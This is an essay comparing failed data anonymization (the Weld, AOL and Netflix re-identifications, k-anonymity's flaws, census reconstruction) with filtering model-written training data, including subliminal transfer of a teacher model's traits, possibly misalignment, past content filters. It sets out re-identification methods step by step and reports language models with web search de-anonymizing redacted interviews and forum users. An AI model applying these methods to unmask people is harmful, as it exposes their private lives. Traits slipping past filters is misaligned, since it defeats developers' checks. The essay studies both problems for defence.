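# What the history of failed data anonymization predicts about content filtering of synthetic training data

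## What do anonymizing records and filtering model outputs have in common?

Data anonymization is the practice of altering records about people so that others can use the records without learning whom they describe. Hospitals, statistical offices and companies have relied on it for decades, mostly by deleting names and other identifying details. Content filtering of synthetic training data is a much younger practice, in which a developer has one language model write text, throws out the examples with unwanted content, and trains another model on the rest. (Synthetic data, in this sense, are training data that a model wrote rather than text that people produced. Privacy statisticians use the same phrase for artificial records that imitate real ones.)

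Anonymizing records and filtering model outputs both involve finding unwanted information in data and removing it before passing the data on. Anonymization often failed because people matched the remaining details against other sources and recovered the names. There is now reason to suspect that filtering model outputs can fail in a similar way. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reported that one model can acquire another's preferences from text with no visible connection to them. How much the history of anonymization can teach us about filtering depends on how alike the two problems are.

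### How one language model trains another

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the output is a sample, the same question can get different answers. A tendency of the model may appear as an outright statement or as slightly different probabilities for ordinary tokens.

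The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (up to a trillion or more of them) that training adjusts. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is a token of the training text, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model uses, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. Training changes $\Theta$ in small steps to make the training text more probable. Developers first train the model on a very large general corpus. This stage is called pretraining and can take months for a large commercial model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and typically takes minutes or hours. For models that generate text, fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining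 with different data.

Van Duijn and colleagues use "base model" for the model that pretraining produces. Work on distillation uses the term slightly more broadly, for whatever model a teacher or student starts from before the further training in question. This can be a raw pretrained model or a finished chat assistant that someone fine-tunes again.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. The model that generates the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a study of synthetic data in many languages, puts the procedure into two lines, which look like this without the notation for languages:

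$$X = T(D_{\text{seed}}), \qquad S = \mathrm{SFT}(S_{\text{base}}, X)$$

The teacher $T$ takes seed material and produces a dataset $X$ of prompts and responses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on $X$ then turns the base model $S_{\text{base}}$ into the student $S$. The teacher is often the stronger model, but it doesn't have to be. It can even have the same weights as the base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which the teacher is the base model with an instruction to be obsessed with cats.

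The cat instruction gives the teacher a trait, meaning a behavioural tendency that shows across many prompts, so a single odd answer does not count as one. A fondness for cats is harmless. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is less so, and people worry most about misalignment, a disposition to act against what the developers intended.

### Why developers generate data and then filter them

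Developers train models on model-written text largely to cut costs. Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also mentions adapting models to specialized fields such as the life sciences in its *Issue Brief* (2026). Developers also use model-written text because the text they want may hardly exist. Few people have written long dialogues between a customer, an assistant and a set of software tools, but a model can write thousands of them.

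A teacher model can also produce far more examples than anyone needs, so it is natural to generate many and keep the best. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Google's translation model generated 128 candidate translations of each source text with a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used an automatic quality score to choose among them. They aimed for no more than 10,000 synthetic examples per language pair. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its open model, covers more than 18 million fine-tuning samples, many of them from teacher models built by other companies. In one part of that project, filtering reduced 920,000 machine-checked proof traces to 300,000 examples.

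A content filter here is a rule, a classifier or a human reader that keeps or drops each training example based on its content. Filters for quality sometimes have a firm criterion, such as whether a program compiles. Developers also filter out things they don't want the student model to pick up from the teacher model, and the criterion for these is much less definite. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 as its teacher, removed "identity leaks" (presumably responses in which the teacher reveals its name or maker) and any response containing Chinese characters. These filters are about as close as model training gets to deleting names from records.

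NVIDIA tried to filter out something more like a trait. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that an audit of the company's synthetic data found some teacher models occasionally writing responses that implicitly favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. NVIDIA then dropped every example that matched keyword patterns, such as "our values" and phrases about "our" nation or party. These patterns catch explicit phrases, so an answer that leans the same way without using any of them can pass the filter.

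A language model can also act as the filter, which avoids the crudeness of keywords. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its model Claude to write scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means. A second model, instructed to act as judge, screened about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts, and only those in which the assistant resisted went into training. For another version of the data, the team gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, then deleted those instructions before training. The team wanted the responses to reflect the instructions even after the deletion, and the effect was visible to a reader because the responses contained more explicit ethical reasoning. The method relies on the fact that text can carry the influence of something no longer in the file.

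Adding a filter $F$ to the two lines above gives

$$S = \mathrm{SFT}(S_{\text{base}}, F(X)).$$

An ordinary content filter works on $X$ alone, one example at a time. It does not use the base model, although the base model and $X$ together determine the student.

### How a data holder anonymizes records

A data holder, such as a hospital or census office, may want to publish records for researchers without revealing whom they describe. It usually deletes the fields that name a person and coarsens others, for example by reducing a date of birth to a year and a postcode to its first few digits. The remaining fields may include quasi-identifiers, which are attributes that do not name anyone but help to single a person out when combined.

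*De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), guidance for federal agencies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a small example. A medical file lists patients' names, medical identification numbers and test results, along with the room and time in which each patient was seen. The holder deletes the names and numbers. Anyone who has a second list, with rooms, times and names, can now match the two files on room and time and read each patient's result. Linking a record back to its subject in this way is called re-identification, and the second list is auxiliary information, meaning whatever the recipient already has and can combine with the data. Because a holder cannot know whether such a list exists, the guidance advises agencies to say "de-identification" instead of "anonymization". People commonly use the older word for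 any attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

Deleting the rooms and times as well is sometimes the right choice, but a researcher studying how infections spread between wards needs exactly those columns. More aggressive deletion generally makes data less accurate, and some risk of inference remains as long as the data contain any information at all. Developers who filter training text face much the same tradeoff. Automatic toxicity filters on web text, for instance, can remove legitimate writing in African American English, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. An empty dataset would transmit no traits, but the student would also learn nothing from it.

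### The correspondence

Placed next to each other, the parts of the two problems line up roughly like this:

| Anonymizing records | Filtering a teacher's outputs |
|---|---|
| A record | A training example |
| The identity of the person described | The teacher's trait |
| Deleting or coarsening identifying fields | The content filter |
| The recipient's auxiliary information | The student's existing weights |
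| Re-identification | The student acquires the trait |

The least obvious and most interesting parallel is between auxiliary information and the student's weights. In the hospital example, the published file identifies patients only to a reader who also has the room list. Whether a record identifies someone depends on both the record and what the recipient already has, so inspecting the record alone can't settle it.

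Training has the same two-sided form. In its simplest version, one step of training on an example $x$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\Theta = \eta \, \nabla_{\Theta} \log P(x; \Theta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and the gradient $\nabla_{\Theta}$ is the direction in which the probability of $x$ rises fastest. That direction depends on the text $x$ and also on the weights $\Theta$ the student has when it meets the text. Two students with different weights can move in different directions on the same example. What a dataset does to a student is then not a property of the dataset alone, and a filter that judges only the text has no access to the other half.

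This is a reason to take the comparison seriously, but it doesn't show that the comparison is right, and the table is still a hypothesis to test. Some of the pairings already look strained. For example, a name belongs to one record, while a trait belongs to the model that wrote all of them. The history of anonymization is a useful guide to filtering if student models pick up traits from text that has passed careful filters, and if it matters which student is trained on that text in the way it matters who receives a medical file. If a moderately better filter stops the transfer, the resemblance is superficial and developers can simply use that filter.

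### Three claims a data holder can make

People who release data or train on it want to be able to say that the data are safe, but they can mean quite different things by "safe."

The weakest claim is that someone looked and found nothing, such as no names in the files or no bias in a few hundred training examples. The strength of this evidence depends on who looked, for how long and what they were looking for. A long record without incidents is the same kind of evidence, and Garfinkel and colleagues warn agencies not to judge a technique by such a record alone.

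A data holder tells others more by reporting that a named test found nothing, because they can repeat the test and argue about its merits. One such test is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of listed quasi-identifiers in the data to be shared by at least *k* records. If the list consists of birth year and state and *k* is 4, someone who knows only a person's birth year and state can never narrow the search to fewer than four records, though someone who also knows the hospital room might be able to. Another is the motivated intruder test, in which competent outsiders try to re-identify people using whatever datasets they can get, and the holder counts what share of their suspected matches are correct. Garfinkel and colleagues recommend such checks as part of a risk assessment but say they provide no provable guarantee.

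Keyword patterns and model judges are specific tests for training data. A dataset filtered with a fixed set of keywords will always pass that same filter, so a developer who reports that the filter finds nothing in the filtered data has shown only that the filter ran. Learning more requires a different test, and data that passes it might still fail a third.

The remaining claim is "no test in this class can find anything". If someone has proved such a claim under stated assumptions, it is a certificate. Unlike even a very long list of passed tests, a certificate covers every test or use in the class, including those nobody has tried yet. The best-known source of certificates about records is differential privacy, which bounds how much any one person's record can change the probability of any output of a data-releasing process. What a certificate guarantees depends entirely on its class and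 assumptions. For example, 4-anonymity could also be called a certificate, but only for the tiny class of recipients who match on birth year and state and know nothing else. The claim must also define "find", because otherwise a test that flags every dataset would refute any certificate.

Claims about either method can sound like guarantees without specifying what they guarantee. When NIST announced guidelines on differential privacy in 2025, it gave the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identification will be impossible. The mathematics does not support that promise. As Garfinkel and colleagues put it, such algorithms limit what an attacker can learn from the release but do not guarantee that privacy will be preserved. A developer who described a filtered dataset as free of its teacher model's biases should, like that vendor, tell buyers exactly what the promise covers,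 starting with which student models it applies to.

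## Why did removing identifying details fail to anonymize data?

In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency that buys health insurance for state employees gave researchers a file of hospital visits. The agency had deleted the patients' names and addresses but kept their ZIP codes (US postal codes), birth dates and sexes. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, realized that she could get the same three details, with names attached, from voter registration records. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), she describes buying the list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters.

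Sweeney used the voter list to find the hospital records of William Weld, the state's governor. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* gives this case as her earliest example. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Joining two files on the details they share, as Sweeney did, is called a linkage attack.

### How many people share a birth date, sex and ZIP code?

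A linkage attack of this kind gives a definite answer when only one person in the area has the combination. How common that is can be worked out roughly by counting. Sweeney takes 365 birthdays, a lifespan of 76 years and two sexes, which makes 365 × 76 × 2 = 55,480 combinations. Cook (2018), in *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, assumes 78 years, gets 56,940 combinations, and compares them with the 9,330 residents of an average ZIP code. There are about six combinations for every resident. If birth dates and sexes fell at random, the chance that none of the other 9,329 residents shares a given person's combination would be

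$$\left(1-\frac{1}{56{,}940}\right)^{9{,}329} \approx e^{-0.164} \approx 0.85.$$

So about 7,900 of the 9,330 residents would be unique. The result depends heavily on the ZIP code's population. The largest ZIP code in Massachusetts had 65,001 residents in Sweeney's data, and by the same formula only 32% of them would be unique.

Sweeney estimated that these three details are likely to single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of the 248 million people in the 1990 census. She divided each ZIP code's population into age bands and counted everyone in a band as likely unique if there were at least as many possible combinations of birth date and sex as people. This rule can overstate how many people are unique. The band from 19 to 24 has 4,380 combinations, so if exactly 4,380 people of that age lived in a ZIP code, the rule would count them all, even though random birth dates would leave only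 about 37% of them unique.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, instead calculated the expected number of people with a birthday to themselves within each ZIP code, sex and year of birth. For *n* people born in the same year, that number is

$$n\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{n-1}.$$

Golle's figure was 63% of the population in 2000 and 61% in 1990. He couldn't definitely explain why Sweeney's was 87%, though he suspected the coarser ZIP code tables of the 1990 census. Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for some of the gap too. By either estimate, most Americans were unique on three details that data holders routinely published. Golle also found that giving only the year of birth cut the figure from 63% to 0.2%, which helps explain why coarsening seemed such a promising defence.

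To name someone whose combination of details is unique, an attacker also needs a list that gives that person's name alongside those details. Sweeney and her team later tried the attack on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had put their DNA data online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of the profiles gave a ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team matched names to 241 of these (42%), and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, allowing for nicknames.

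### When any detail can identify someone

Coarsening birth dates and ZIP codes is not enough to anonymize data, because other details can also identify people. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. The data had no birth date column to coarsen, but people search for their own towns, relatives and ailments. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people surnamed Arnold. Reporters at *The New York Times* used these and other queries to identify the user as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

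Two months later Netflix released 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The company had removed everything except the ratings and their dates. It told customers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because it had published only a small sample and altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested this claim in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. Their attacker knows a few films the target has rated and roughly how and when the target rated them, but may be wrong about some of this. The attack has four steps.

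1. Weight each known film by its rarity. If $n_i$ subscribers rated film $i$, its weight is $1/\log n_i$. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
2. Give every released record a score for how well it fits the attacker's knowledge:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\log n_i}\left(e^{-|\rho_i-\rho'_i|/1.5} + e^{-|d_i-d'_i|/30}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ and $d_i$ are the rating (in stars) and date (in days) that the attacker believes are correct, and $\rho'_i$ and $d'_i$ are those in the record. A perfect match on a film earns 2 before weighting, and a match that is off by one star and two weeks earns 0.51 + 0.63 = 1.14. The attacker then divides the difference between the two highest scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is above 1.5, the attacker accepts the top record as the match. Otherwise, the attacker concludes that the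 target isn't in the data or that they know too little about the target to find the record.

If the attacker is wrong about a detail, the right record scores lower but isn't ruled out, so small alterations by the publisher do little to stop the attack. Netflix seems to have altered very little anyway. Narayanan and Shmatikov got the true histories of two acquaintances and found at most 1 changed rating out of 306 for one and 5 out of 229 for the other. The last step of the attack accounts for the chance that the target isn't in the released sample. When the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the attack again, it usually returned no match, which was correct.

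An attacker who knew eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and their dates to within two weeks could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves, so these figures measure how much an attacker would need to know, not how easily they could learn it. For a more realistic test, they used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), though the site's terms of use limited them to a few dozen users. Two of those users matched Netflix records with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations, while nearly all the others had gaps of no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are unlikely to be coincidence.

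A few facts can pick out one person among 480,189. Suppose that every wrong record agrees with the target's on at most half of the target's ratings. The chance that a wrong record agrees with *m* randomly chosen ratings is then at most $1/2^m$, and the expected number of wrong records that fit all of them is at most $480{,}189/2^m$. At *m* = 26, this is below 0.01. If the number of subscribers doubled, the attacker would need only one more fact. The real attack needs far fewer than 26 because it uses rare films and dates.

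Netflix could not have prevented re-identification by deleting particular columns. Almost every film had ratings from hundreds or thousands of people, so no single film was a quasi-identifier in the ordinary sense. The films that could identify a subscriber depended on what the attacker knew about that person. A colleague might remember films the subscriber had mentioned in conversation, while a stranger might find different ones on IMDb.

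Movements and purchases are at least as distinctive as taste in films. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) studied 15 months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a rough location and an hour, singled out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little. According to the paper's fitted formula, records with a tenth of the resolution would still leave about four-fifths as many people unique. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye et al., 2015) found that four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million credit card users. Both studies measured uniqueness within a dataset and did not attach names to the records.

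Publishing only a sample of the records was also supposed to protect people, because an attacker who found a match couldn't be sure it was the target. Someone outside the sample might have the same details. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, fitted a statistical model to the published records and used it to calculate how likely a match was to be correct in the full population. They estimated that an attacker with 15 demographic attributes could correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Few attackers know 15 such facts about a stranger, but the missing records leave little doubt for one who does.

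### k-anonymity and its repairs

The attack on the Massachusetts records also inspired the best-known attempt at a rule that a data holder could check. Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in 1998, and data holders usually reach its minimum group size of *k* by coarsening the quasi-identifiers. In symbols, if $Q$ is the set of quasi-identifiers, a release with records $y_1, \dots, y_N$ is k-anonymous if

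$$\left|\{\,m : y_m(Q) = y_n(Q)\,\}\right| \ge k \quad \text{for every } n,$$

where $y_n(Q)$ means the quasi-identifiers of record $n$.

Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give an invented hospital release of twelve records that satisfies the rule with *k* = 4. Grouped by their quasi-identifiers, the records look like this:

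| Records | ZIP code | Age | Medical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 130xx | Under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 5–8 | 130xx | 40 or over | Cancer, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 9–12 | 130xx | 30–39 | Cancer, cancer, cancer, cancer |

Suppose you know that your neighbour is 35, lives in ZIP code 13012 and was a patient at this hospital. You can't tell which of the last four records is your neighbour's, but all four patients have cancer, so you know your neighbour does too. The rule hides which row belongs to whom, but it doesn't restrict what the rows in a group reveal together.

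Researchers repaired this with l-diversity, which requires the sensitive values in each group to vary. In the version that Ganta and colleagues use, if a fraction $p_s$ of a group has condition $s$, then the group must satisfy

$$-\sum_s p_s \log p_s \ge \log \ell.$$

The left side is the group's entropy, which measures how evenly the conditions are spread. For the patients under 30, the fractions are ¼, ¼ and ½, and the largest $\ell$ that satisfies the inequality is about 2.8. For the cancer group, the entropy is zero, so the largest $\ell$ is 1 and the release fails any requirement above 1.

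Even when a group contains diverse conditions, someone can learn a lot about the people in it. Suppose 1% of the patients in a table have HIV, but in one group half have HIV and half have flu. The group has $\ell = 2$, yet learning that someone belongs to it raises their apparent chance of having HIV from 1% to 50%. A further repair, t-closeness, requires the distribution of conditions in each group to be within a distance *t* of the distribution in the whole table. This protects patients by weakening the link between their condition and their age or address, but researchers often want to study that link. Meeting the requirement also takes very large groups. On US census data with *k* = 10, Ganta and colleagues found that the average group had 45 people under plain k-anonymity, about 450 with l-diversity added ($\ell = 5$), and close to 1,300 with t-closeness ($t = 0.4$).

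These repairs all concern a single release. Ganta and colleagues considered what happens when a second hospital in the same city publishes its own table. In their example, Alice is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has recently visited both hospitals, and her employer knows this. The patients in her group in the first table have AIDS, heart disease or viral infections. The second hospital's table is 6-anonymous, and the patients in her group there have AIDS, tuberculosis, flu or cancer. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis even though each table satisfied the rule.

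Ganta and colleagues then tried this on two census databases, with occupation as the secret. From each database they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and they anonymized the samples separately with *k* = 5. Intersecting the groups revealed the exact occupation of around 12% of the shared people in one database and around 60% in the other. It narrowed the occupation to four possibilities or fewer for more than 60% in the first and around 95% in the second. Larger values of *k* reduced the damage. Adding l-diversity or t-closeness also helped but left considerable leaks, since two varied lists of occupations can have just one in common. Ganta and colleagues note that the designers of these rules had not meant them for independent releases, but a hospital can't know what every other hospital, insurer and laboratory will publish about its patients.

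Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that k-anonymity can fail even when the data holder counts every column as a quasi-identifier. His attack doesn't need a second dataset. Most of the attacks above use columns that the data holder didn't count, so a stricter version of k-anonymity would count them all. All the refinements then become the same rule, and every record is identical to at least $k-1$ others in every column.

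The attack works because sensible software hides no more than it has to. Suppose a 2-anonymous table has two columns, "old" and "rich", and contains exactly two records that say "old: hidden, rich: no". If both people were old, or neither was, the software could have left the "old" value in both records and they would still be identical. Since it hid the value, the attacker can infer that one of them is old and the other is not.

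Cohen proved that, for some datasets, this kind of reasoning works against every method that coarsens values along a fixed hierarchy (such as city, state, country) and never coarsens more than necessary. An attacker can recover hidden detail in a constant fraction of the records for one fairly natural kind of clustered data, and can recover everything with high probability for a more contrived kind. Cohen proved only that such datasets exist, not that a typical hospital file is one of them. He had not tested the attack on the available software packages, and knew of none that guarantees to coarsen as little as possible. Still, the result disproves the assumption that k-anonymity is safe for any data as long as every column is protected.

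### Language models and redacted text

Data holders can apply rules to the columns of a table. Interviews, forum posts and medical notes have no columns, so data holders usually find and mask the names, employers and places in the text. An investigator could often identify the speaker from the remaining text, but the search might take hours, and few people would bother. Language models that can search the web have made this much less work.

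In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. A language model with web search traced six of the 24 to specific publications, including some dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. When Li reported this, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the same interviews and judged that they had correctly identified nine. In both studies, the researchers could not check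 their answers with the participants.

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and handles from summaries of the users' posts, then gave the summaries to a model with web search. The model identified 226 of the 338 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly. This cost $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying very hard to stay anonymous, so the rate for more careful users is probably lower.

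Lermen and colleagues also compared their language-model method with an adaptation of the Netflix attack. Both methods had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they set each method to skip uncertain matches so that 99% of its guesses were right, the older method found 0.1% of the accounts and the language models found 45.1%. The older method needs tidy lists of attributes such as cities and employers, whereas a language model can use anything a person writes.

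Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on the public biographies of real people, so the correct identities were known. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. Wen and Li then selected 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified, and used a standard tool to mask the names of people, places and organizations. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of these interviews. Average accuracy across the twelve model set-ups tested fell from 75.1% to 62.0%. The tool looks for names, but a job description, a project and a span of years can together identify someone who isn't named.

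More aggressive editing protected identities better. Replacing the identifying facts with plausible false ones lowered the models' average accuracy to 34.2%, and no model identified the right person in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some of the other models detected the contradictions this created, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. Wen and Li also used earlier successful attacks to train a small model to mark risky passages, and deleting those passages lowered average accuracy to 35.1%. Better filters therefore help, but none of those tested was enough to stop the attacks.

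Three of the models could identify 15% to 28% of the 822 subjects without searching the web, from what they had learned about these people during training. A data holder who checked which web pages matched an interview would have missed this auxiliary information because it was in the models' weights.

Writing can reveal its author even when it contains no biographical details. Scientific journals often hide authors' names from reviewers, and *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested how well this works when the reader already has a few candidates in mind. It reports that models picked the right author 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers under the same conditions. A model might therefore identify the author of a submission in which a journal editor saw nothing revealing.

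### How often does re-identification succeed?

Some specialists think stories like these have led people to overestimate the risk. *The "Re-Identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) re-examines the Massachusetts case. Cambridge had nearly 100,000 residents, but only 54,805 of them were on the voter list. Another man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code could have been among the rest, so the list alone couldn't prove that the hospital record was Weld's. The match was convincing because Weld had collapsed at a public event and newspapers had reported his hospital stay. Barth-Jones is right that this makes the governor a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary patient. But a newspaper report is auxiliary information too, and ordinary patients have neighbours and colleagues who know when they were in hospital.

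*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks. On average, they re-identified about a quarter of the records, but many of the datasets were small and the uncertainty was large. Only two of the 14 were on data that the holder had de-identified according to existing standards. One of those two used health data, and it re-identified 2 of 15,000 patients (0.013%). El Emam and colleagues concluded that the successful attacks were mostly on badly prepared data.

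In *Big Data and Innovation, Setting the Record Straight*, Cavoukian and Castro (2014) complained that commentators treat evidence that records are unique as proof that someone can name the people in them. De Montjoye and colleagues had named nobody in the phone data, and the IMDb test had produced two likely matches out of 480,189 subscribers. Cavoukian and Castro worried that exaggerated fears would discourage useful research and lead organizations to give up on de-identification.

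Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied in *No Silver Bullet* that researchers usually stop once they have proved their point. Two matches from a few dozen IMDb users are very weak evidence of how many a determined company could find with a full copy of the site. No one can calculate the probability of future attacks without knowing what data future attackers will have. This seems to me the crux of the disagreement, and Narayanan and Felten have the better argument. A low success rate is good evidence about past attackers with the information they had, but it gives a data holder much less reason for confidence about attackers with more information or better tools.

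Cohen chose his real-world target with the claim about badly prepared data in mind. Harvard and MIT had published the records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform, EdX. Specialists in privacy and statistics oversaw the anonymization, which followed official guidance on student records and aimed for 5-anonymity. They applied the rule separately to 17 overlapping sets of quasi-identifiers, such as a student's sex, year of birth, country and number of forum posts in one course. When all these columns were combined, 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique. Cohen looked for 135 of the most exposed students on LinkedIn, where people list the certificates they have earned, and found three, with an estimated confidence of 90% to 95%. From these matches, he learned that each had failed to complete a course.

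Three out of 135 is not many, and Cohen had picked students who were unusually easy to distinguish. This gives some support to the view that most people in a carefully prepared file are hard to find, but it doesn't show that careful preparation prevents re-identification. Wen and Li's results for the real Anthropic interviews are similar. Among all 1,250 transcripts, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived repeated checks, though they had no way to confirm them.

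Re-identification no longer always requires a highly skilled expert, which undermines another argument for de-identification. Cohen recounts that defenders of de-identification have dismissed attacks published in specialized computer science journals as of little practical concern because they require such expertise. Li got similar results by typing requests into ordinary consumer chatbots. Lermen and colleagues point out that their models mostly rely on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognize, so the main change is in how much time and money each attempt takes. Success rates measured when an attempt took an expert several hours are poor predictors of success when an attempt takes a few minutes and costs less than a dollar.

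### What the recipient already had

A data holder can check whether a file contains names, or whether every group has at least five records, by looking at the file. The holder of a k-anonymous table must also guess which columns outsiders might know, but only once, before publication. After that, the file stays the same while more outside information becomes available. Li notes, for example, that some of the scientists described papers still under review, and that their interviews may become identifiable when the papers come out.

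The missing information was a voter list for the Massachusetts records, public film reviews for Netflix, and a table from another hospital for Alice. Cohen's attacker has no second dataset but knows how the software decides what to hide. Some of the language models needed only what they had learned in training. Each rule applied only to the released data, but the risk depended on those data combined with whatever the recipient already had.

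## What did differential privacy change?

A data holder who distrusts rules like k-anonymity can keep the records private and publish only statistics, such as the number of patients with diabetes in each age group, so that there is no individual's row to look up. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that statistics can also reveal the records if they are numerous and accurate enough. Their theorem covers every method of producing the statistics, so a better rule about what to hide cannot prevent this.

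### Rebuilding a database from its statistics

Suppose a clinic has four patients, Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev, and publishes the number with diabetes in each of four overlapping groups. A real clinic would describe a group as something like "patients under 60", but assume an attacker knows who belongs to each.

| Group | Patients with diabetes |
|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Carla | 2 |
| Ann, Ben, Dev | 2 |
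| Ann, Carla, Dev | 1 |
| Ben, Carla, Dev | 1 |

No single count reveals anyone's diagnosis, but together they do. Every patient belongs to three of the four groups, so each case of diabetes is counted three times. The counts add up to six, so two patients have diabetes. Both are among Ann, Ben and Carla, so Dev doesn't have it. The second row rules out Carla in the same way, which leaves Ann and Ben.

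Dinur and Nissim's theorem applies even to counts with added error, which is the obvious defence. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof. Each of *n* people has a secret yes or no, and the attacker gets the number of yeses in every possible group of them. If every count is within $\alpha n$ of the truth, the attacker can recover all but $4\alpha n$ of the secrets. With errors of up to 5% of *n*, the attacker can still recover 80% of them.

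To see why, take 100 patients and counts that are off by at most 5. The attacker searches for any list of 100 diagnoses that fits all the published counts to within 5. Suppose a list wrongly marks 11 sick patients as healthy. The clinic has published a count for every possible group, including those 11 people. Their true count is 11, so the published one is at least 6. The list implies a count of 0, which is off by more than 5, so the attacker, who checks every count, rejects the list. Any list that fits all the counts therefore marks at most 10 sick patients as healthy and, by the same argument, at most 10 healthy patients as sick.

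No clinic will publish counts for every possible group that can be formed from 100 patients, because there are about $10^{30}$ of them. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version of the attack, which needs counts for only a modest multiple of *n* randomly chosen groups, where *n* is the number of people, and finds the list with a standard optimization method (linear programming). This version requires more accurate counts, with errors well below $\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, or 1%, which is roughly the error from counting a random half of the people and doubling the result. Large agencies often publish figures more accurate than that. The practical attack still works if up to a quarter of the counts are badly wrong.

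Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth summarize the lesson in a textbook that Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues quote: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." But less accurate answers do not automatically preserve privacy. If a clinic published the complete records of a random half of its patients, this attack would fail because nobody could reconstruct the other half, but the clinic would have exposed everyone in the half it published.

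### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tried a reconstruction attack on its own publications. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* that the Bureau had long treated individual records as dangerous and tables as safe. It released only a 10% sample of individual records from the 2010 census and hid any location with fewer than 100,000 people. Its tables went down to the census block, which can have a single resident. The Bureau swapped some households between locations before it made the tables, but it then published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people, or nearly 500 per person.

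A reader can reconstruct the records for some census blocks without a computer. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table shows a single resident, who is white, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. Larger blocks take more work, because each published count is an equation that the hidden records must satisfy. For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, software found that only one set of 16 records satisfies every equation.

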